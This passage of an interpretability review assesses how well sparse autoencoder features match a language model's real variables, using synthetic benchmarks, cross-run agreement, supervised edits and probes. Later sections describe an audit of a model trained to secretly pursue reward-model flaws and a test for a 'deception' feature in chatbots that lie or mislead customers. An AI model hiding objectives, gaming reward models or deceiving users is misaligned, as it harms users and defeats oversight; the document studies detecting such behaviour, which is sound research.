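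Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. To match the data, they gave each dictionary 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features. They counted a planted direction as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In the simpler version, all planted features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the planted features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

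Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so by the uniqueness condition described earlier, each vector in this case had only one exact description with at most 50 active features. Three designs still learned different directions, and their reconstructions were fairly good but imperfect.

In the more realistic version, some planted features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reconstructed the data about equally well, with an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

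The dictionaries mostly found the most common features. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data while missing almost all the rare features. This matters for safety research because a variable for deception, if a network has one, might be active very rarely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the artificial data more like what people expect from language. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made some tend to occur together. They also arranged many of the features in hierarchies, such as golden retriever under dog and dog under animal. A feature could be active only if its parent was, and features with the same parent, such as two breeds of dog, could not be active together.

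They gave the dictionaries only 4,096 features, because a dictionary for a real model probably has fewer features than the model has variables. For each feature, they found the planted feature with the closest direction and measured how well the two agreed on when they were active. The best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries failed to separate.

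The dictionary with the best reconstruction again did not have the best features. A Matryoshka dictionary, whose smaller sections are also trained to reconstruct the input on their own, matched the planted features best despite a poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction but matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers made the planted directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved further but its features got worse.

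Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK closest to the planted directions and Matryoshka furthest away. They averaged over all the planted features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over matched pairs, and the two teams trained their dictionaries differently. These differences may explain the reversal, but the reversal is still a reason not to choose a design based on one synthetic result. Both teams found that a dictionary can reconstruct its input well and still recover the planted features poorly.

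### Testing the metrics on planted features

Planted features can also show whether a metric gives higher scores to the dictionaries that recover them better. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench data and compared their scores on several metrics with how well they recovered the planted directions.

Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts involving at least one planted feature common enough for the dictionary to cover. For concepts based only on features too rare to cover, the correlation was between −0.41 and 0.23, as expected for a negative control. Sparse probing can therefore help rank dictionaries even though random ones also get high scores, but it is less useful for telling good dictionaries apart. With 16 features per classifier, nearly all the trained dictionaries had an accuracy above 0.99 on single planted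 features, while the average cosine between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The spurious correlation removal metric did much worse. It starts with a classifier that relies on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting profession. Researchers switch off the features most closely associated with that attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin included a perfect dictionary, made from the planted directions and their exact activations. With ten features switched off, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With 500 switched off, dictionaries that had recovered the planted directions better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

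A random dictionary only shows how often false claims pass, so it could not have revealed this problem. The perfect dictionary shows that a correct answer can fail, which lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Chanin could not run this check on explanation scores or RAVEL, because artificial vectors contain no text to describe and RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers can change.

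### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum standard. Its activations are constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what sparse autoencoders are meant to handle, so they argue that a design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on real models. In support, they point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct activations poorly but learn good features in both settings.

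The argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. The benchmark's creators set the overlap between directions to the level they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If the real model has far fewer features, or if their arrangement makes them easier to recover, the benchmark could be too strict. The data used by Korznikov and colleagues may be harder still, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Their dictionaries for Gemma typically had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, about a third as many per dimension, although nobody knows how many variables are active at once in Gemma itself.

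Synthetic data could also be too easy. Some concepts may not correspond to single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to include. Success on synthetic data also may not carry over to real networks. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, TopK recovered planted features far better than the other designs, but on Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK competed with the trained version only about as well as frozen versions of the other designs did with theirs. They concluded that TopK's advantage on planted features came from the simplified setting.

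These benchmarks also have no later layers that compute anything from the activations. Recovering a planted direction therefore shows that a dictionary found one of the quantities that generated its data, but not that a network uses that quantity. In the toy network, a dictionary with separate features for A and B would have recovered both perfectly, even though the output ignored B.

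## Evidence from labels, methods and behaviour outside the dictionary

Researchers know the correct features in artificial data, but not in a real language model. They can still test a feature against something its dictionary did not produce, such as a second dictionary, human labels, a rival method or the model's recorded behaviour. Each of these removes one source of circularity but leaves others.

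### Do other dictionaries find the same features?

The simplest check is to train the dictionary again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting values differed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two Pythia dictionaries one to one with an algorithm that maximises the average cosine similarity between partners, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. After training seven more dictionaries on Pythia, they found that about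 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Chance would almost never produce a match, because unrelated directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A feature that recurs is therefore not an accident of the starting values. But the runs share the network, the text and the loss. The merged feature "A with B" from the toy network would recur across runs because it lowers the loss. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, also gives the same directions every time on the same data, but researchers don't take this as evidence that a network computes with principal components.

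The threshold is also loose. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with A, so this rule would count the merged direction and A as the same feature.

The share of recurring features depends on how researchers build the dictionary. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty than for those that keep the *k* largest activations. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement between smaller dictionaries trained on GPT-2. The 30% figure therefore applies to one set of choices, not to sparse autoencoders in general.

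Features without a counterpart had lower explanation scores on average, but some scored well. One had a detection score of 0.865 for a description about abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A good explanation score therefore does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another run.

### When dictionaries disagree

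Disagreement shows that the dictionaries are not unique, but not that their features are noise. Suppose a network uses a three-dimensional space. One dictionary describes it with the three axes, and another with the directions (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles and span the same space. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule every feature would count as missing from the other dictionary.

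In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something like this in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer's residual stream, then compared decoder directions, using the same threshold, to measure how often each feature had a match in the other dictionaries. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

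The unstable features still shared structure. Their directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the space they covered in one run also accounted for much of the variation among unstable features in other runs. The dictionaries apparently covered the same region of the activation space but divided it differently. A researcher could then defend a claim about the region, but not a claim that any one direction in it is a unit of the network.

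Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result to GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, but removing the unstable ones still damaged next-token prediction much less. This is better evidence for the stable features than recurrence alone, since GPT-2's own later layers produced the outcome. It shows that the stable features carry information the model uses for prediction, but not that they divide this information as the model does.

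Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the added feature counts it twice.

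In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely and represent others too coarsely.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four of them to represent each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

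This is good evidence that many features of large dictionaries are compounds of simpler describable directions, but it is weaker evidence about the network. The second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, and it left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. A network could also treat "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction is close to a sum of others. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

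### Making dictionaries agree

If inconsistency comes from poor training, better training should reduce it. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a separate calculation for each activation vector. Given the current decoder directions *D* and constant **c**, they look for the activations **a** that solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}\geq 0}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{c}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

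They then correct the size of the nonzero activations, update the directions and repeat. They also add a penalty when features that are active together point in nearly the same direction. An ordinary encoder estimates the activations in one step, and Choi and colleagues suspect that its errors lead different runs to learn different dictionaries.

On two language models and two image models, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the activations of matched features had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder. They are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competitor on each measure, so the improvement is mostly in the activations.

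Choi and colleagues built 16 sets of artificial data, in which methods that agreed more across runs also came closer to the planted directions, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using consistency as a guide when the true directions are unknown. But they built the data as sparse sums of fixed directions, so the methods' main assumption was true by construction. They also state that consistency does not establish that a method has recovered the true directions.

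Their own results give two further reasons for caution. Without the extra penalty, agreement between runs on the image model CLIP was higher (0.85 instead of 0.78), but about 5,600 of the 12,288 features were duplicates. Duplicate features can therefore raise the measured agreement. The features also changed with the dictionary's size. A "golden retriever" feature in a small dictionary for CLIP corresponded to six features, for things like fur, tails and muzzles, in a dictionary four times as large. Better training can make runs of the same size agree, but that agreement doesn't show which size is right.

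### Dictionaries built from known attributes

Researchers can also build a dictionary from labels, instead of learning it from activations alone, and use it as a standard of comparison. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They used a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers already understood this task unusually well, because Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced in 2023 how the model does it. Some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and others avoid that name and copy the remaining one.

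Makelov and colleagues described each sentence with three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Their supervised feature for an attribute's value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_{v} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{attribute}=v) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{x})$$

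The edit that changes "Mary" to "Mike" inside the network subtracts Mary's feature and adds Mike's. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average is (2, 1) overall, (5, 1) for Mary and (2, 4) for Mike. Subtracting the overall average gives (3, 0) as Mary's feature and (0, 3) as Mike's, so the edit turns an activation of (5.5, 1.5) into (2.5, 4.5).

The names and positions vary independently in these sentences, so an average over sentences in which Mary is the right answer is not biased towards any particular repeated name. In ordinary text, related things tend to occur together, so an average over examples of one can also reflect the others.

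A good edit should have the same effect as replacing the whole activation with the one from a sentence that contains the name Mike. Excluding edits to the repeated name, where making no edit often gave the same prediction, the supervised edits had this effect more than 80% of the time. Three supervised features per activation were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on the task.

Makelov and colleagues then tested sparse autoencoders in the same places. For each sentence, they searched for the features that would bring the activation closest to its target, whether or not those features matched the three attributes. This avoids penalising a dictionary merely because it divides the task differently from the way the researchers did.

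Edits using dictionaries trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the right answer, with up to six features per edit. Dictionaries trained on general web text often needed 32 or more features, and some edits came close to replacing the entire reconstruction. Task dictionaries with frozen random decoders did about as well as those trained on web text. However, Makelov and colleagues had done little tuning. In later experiments, better-trained task dictionaries came close to the supervised edits while changing only two features, although their edits removed more of the activation. The gap between dictionary edits and supervised edits is therefore partly due to the particular dictionaries used rather than a limit of the method.

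Makelov and colleagues also found that dictionary training can miss information that a network uses. One attention head used both names, and removing either had a similar effect on the output. Across a wide range of training settings, the dictionaries found clear features for the name that should come next but few for the repeated name, whose supervised features were slightly smaller. When the researchers shrank the other name's features in the activations, the dictionaries found more features for the repeated name. The size of features in the activations therefore determined what the dictionaries contained, as the reconstruction loss would lead one to expect.

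The order of the names has only two possible values, but the same dictionaries split it into ten or more features without a clear meaning. A person who inspected these features would probably not guess that the network represents one simple fact.

### Extending the comparison to other models

Few tasks have been traced as thoroughly as this one, so Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the search for places in a model where an attribute matters. They changed one attribute in a prompt, used gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads contributed to the change in output, and built supervised features at the most important places. They added a second task, in which the model must continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and tested public dictionaries for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

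Supervised edits succeeded more than 80% of the time on the pattern task in all three models. In Gemma, edits with 16 dictionary features succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on the one group of connections where editing had a clear effect. Larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones.

These comparisons are less fair than Makelov and colleagues' because the public dictionaries describe the residual stream, while the edits change the outputs of attention heads. To use the dictionaries there, Venhoff and colleagues select active features that point in a similar direction to the head's output and fit new activations for them. The dictionary's encoder was not trained on head outputs, so some failures may come from this conversion.

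In both studies, the labels come from how the researchers wrote the prompts and the outcome comes from the original network. Neither depends on the dictionary, so a learned feature can fail the test. But the choice of supervised attributes is also a hypothesis. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that fundamentally different attributes could fit the model equally well. When they combined each name with its position, the resulting features ended up behaving like the original three, which gives their choice some support. The successful edits support it more strongly, because they show that the model responds to these attributes approximately as the hypothesis predicts. Neither result shows that GPT-2 uses exactly three variables for this task.

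### Rival methods on the same labels

Makelov and colleagues' standard requires knowledge of how a task works. A cheaper comparison asks only whether dictionary features help to predict labels that people assigned. The natural rival is a linear probe, a classifier that works on the whole activation vector:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$$

Here σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sparse probe uses the activations of a few dictionary features in place of **x**. Those activations are calculated from **x**, so they cannot contain information that **x** lacks. They could still make the label easier to learn from a few examples, or to recognise in unfamiliar text, if the dictionary had found the right units.

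In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage on 113 classification tasks, including conditions with few examples, noisy labels and changes in the kind of text. Dictionary features did better on some tasks, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that year about detecting harmful requests, finding that ordinary probes worked better on unfamiliar prompts, and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

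Dictionaries that are more consistent between runs do not seem to have features closer to the categories people use. Choi and colleagues ran their more consistent dictionaries on the same 113 tasks. With five features per task, these dictionaries had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.78 on Pythia-160M, within the range of 0.74 to 0.80 for the six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

If a probe outperforms a dictionary on a known concept, that is evidence against the claim that the dictionary is the best tool for that concept, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the network uses the dictionary's features. The network's variables may not correspond to the labels, in which case a probe can combine many variables into one useful prediction. A probe can also succeed by using a quantity that has no effect on later layers.

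Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that people should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Training a probe requires labels, whereas a dictionary can draw attention to something nobody thought to label. This is a fair defence of the method, and it explains why dictionaries may still be useful even if they lose to probes on standard tasks. But their discoveries still need testing. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can collect examples without using the encoder, label them, and compare the feature with a probe trained on those labels.

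### Predicting mistakes in reasoning

A prediction can be tested against an outcome that is independent of the dictionary, even if all of its inputs come from the dictionary. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning was correct. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and made a graph for each step. A classifier then predicted correctness from summary statistics of each graph, such as the number of active features, their distribution across layers and how densely they were connected.

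The tasks were arithmetic, true-or-false logic, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A program checked the arithmetic and logic. For GSM8K, a larger language model judged each step, and people reviewed a substantial part of its judgements. None of these labels depended on the transcoders.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for detecting incorrect steps. The probes are classifiers trained on the model's average internal state during the step.

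| Task | Graph classifier | Best of ten baselines | Better of two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

When set to catch 95% of the arithmetic mistakes, the graph classifier would also flag about 37% of the correct steps, compared with 63% for the best baseline. The graphs contain information about mistakes, which their construction did not guarantee.

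It is less clear what this information shows about the features. The classifier uses the number of active features and the connections between them, but not their intended meanings. A difficult calculation might activate more features in any dictionary, including one whose units do not match the network's variables. A graph from a random dictionary would test this explanation, but the ten baselines do not include one.

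The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using graphs from the benefit of having more inputs. The probes received one averaged state, while the graph classifier received figures from every layer, plus the model's final probability and its uncertainty over the next token. Those last two each scored only about 0.6 on arithmetic when used alone, so they are unlikely to account for the whole result, but the same classifier with matching figures from ordinary neurons would be a fairer baseline.

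Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of a mistake were highly specific to the type of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic may not detect mistakes in word problems. This is evidence against a general "faulty reasoning" pattern, but the graphs could still describe each kind of calculation correctly. In exploratory experiments, they also corrected some mistakes by changing individual transcoder features. The corrected answers are evidence from outside the dictionary, although the direction of the change again came from the dictionary.

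### Searching for a planted objective

Anthropic researchers went further in 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective, so they knew what an investigation should find. The objective was to do whatever the model had learned would score highly with reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The training text had described various supposed flaws in how reward models score. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

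The teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, but also conversations designed to expose odd behaviour and searches through the training data. The one team that could only converse with the model did not find it.

The target is fully independent of the dictionaries, since none was used to choose it. But the audit does not isolate the autoencoders' contribution. The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals, and the data held direct clues to the objective. To measure that contribution, an experimenter would give every team the same weights, data and time, and assign autoencoders to half of the teams at random.

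Even a clear advantage in such an experiment would support only the claim that the features help investigators make discoveries, not that their labels are accurate. An investigator might follow a badly labelled feature to a revealing document and still reach the right conclusion.

### Must a feature match the network's own variable?

The researchers who made these comparisons differ in what they want from a feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues define a feature as a building block that the model uses, which is a claim about the network itself.

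A good argument for the practical view is that people can measure whether a feature helps them edit an answer or find a bug, whereas the network may have no single correct list of variables. For example, if the network uses a two-dimensional plane, any pair of axes in that plane describes it, so asking which pair is real would be a mistake. Makelov and colleagues add that a feature could give useful control even if no person could interpret it.

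But a feature's usefulness depends on the alternatives and on the test conditions. A feature that detects harmful requests is not useful if a probe detects them better with less effort. A merged feature like "A with B" stops being useful once someone relies on it in conditions where one can occur without the other.

Some of the original hopes for dictionaries depend on that kind of reliance. Paulo and Belrose quote the ambition of checking that a model will never lie, which would require knowing every way it could lie. A useful selection of features cannot establish this, because something outside the selection might produce the lie. A feature's good record on ordinary conversations also would not justify trusting it on a rare attempt to deceive that differs from all of them.

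The right standard therefore depends on the intended use. If the outcome is easy to observe and mistakes do little harm, as when a company adjusts the tone of a chatbot, testing usefulness directly is enough. If people want to predict behaviour they have not yet observed, they need evidence that the feature follows the network's own computation, or at least a region of activation space that the network uses. The claim about a region is often easier to defend, because many individual directions fail to recur.

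### An outside test for one feature

A researcher who finds a feature labelled "deception" may want to know whether a chatbot uses that feature when it deceives. No published test combines every safeguard in this section, but existing methods can implement each one.

The researcher first states a prediction, for example that changing the feature will lower the share of deceptive answers by at least 30 percentage points and alter accuracy on unrelated questions by less than 5. The researcher must also choose the layer, the size of the change and the number of prompts in advance, using prompts that are left out of the test. Otherwise the researcher could report the best of many attempts.

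Next come inputs on which rival labels disagree. The table shows what three labels predict while the chatbot writes its answer.

| What the chatbot does | "The chatbot is deceiving" | "The text is about deception" | "The text contains a secret" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about a secret password | Active | Active | Active |
| Summarises a news report about fraud | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Reveals a secret password with permission | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
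| Praises a product after reading that it is faulty | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Three of the four cases can distinguish between the labels. The exception is the lie about a password, which is the easiest case to think of. People should write the other three without looking at which passages activate the feature. Each needs many versions, with topics and wording varied independently of whether the answer is deceptive.

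The researcher then finds a direction **v** without the dictionary, by subtracting the average activation during honest answers from the average during deceptive ones and scaling the result to length 1. In the toy network, the same procedure applied to B would give approximately (−0.03, 1). Pushing along this direction would barely change the output, which would reveal the merged feature.

To test **v**, the researcher pairs each deceptive answer with a similar honest one and exchanges only the part of the activation that lies along **v**:

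$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_{\text{honest}}-\mathbf{x})\right]\mathbf{v}$$

This sets the activation along **v** to a value that occurred naturally, so it avoids the extreme values common in steering. The researcher does the same with the feature's decoder direction **d**, also scaled to length 1. Everything else in the original network runs normally, with no frozen attention, fixed MLP outputs or replacement model.

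Comparing the effects of the two directions shows more than testing either one alone. Suppose their cosine is 0.7. If the network responds only to **v**, a small step along **d** should have about 70% of the effect of an equal step along **v**, and the part of **d** orthogonal to **v** should have no effect. If **d** has the larger effect, it captures something that the labels alone did not provide. If the two are equally effective, the network may be using a region that contains both, and there is no reason to call **d** the network's variable.

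The measure of success should not depend on anyone's opinion of the label. For example, a program can check whether an answer contains the true password, and blinded raters can judge whether each answer in the faulty product case misleads the customer.

Finally, the whole procedure needs a null control. Random directions with a matched effect on next-token probabilities can serve as a basic control, but a single one is too easy a comparison if the researcher found the "deception" feature by searching 30,000 candidates. A fairer control is to search a random dictionary in the same way and test the best candidate. If the best candidates from 3 of 100 random dictionaries pass, the estimated probability that a false claim passes is 3%.

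The researcher also needs cases that should pass, since a test that nothing can pass is uninformative. One way to get them is to train copies of the model so that their answers depend on a known attribute, then check how often the test detects that attribute. If it does so 80% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 27. That figure assumes that deception resembles the planted attributes, and it applies only to the prediction the researcher wrote down, not to every meaning of "deception".

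The test could also fail even if the feature at the layer being changed is part of the network's normal computation. Networks can carry the same information in several places, so changing one layer may have little effect. To allow for this, the researcher can plan from the start to run a second version of the test with exchanges at several layers at once.
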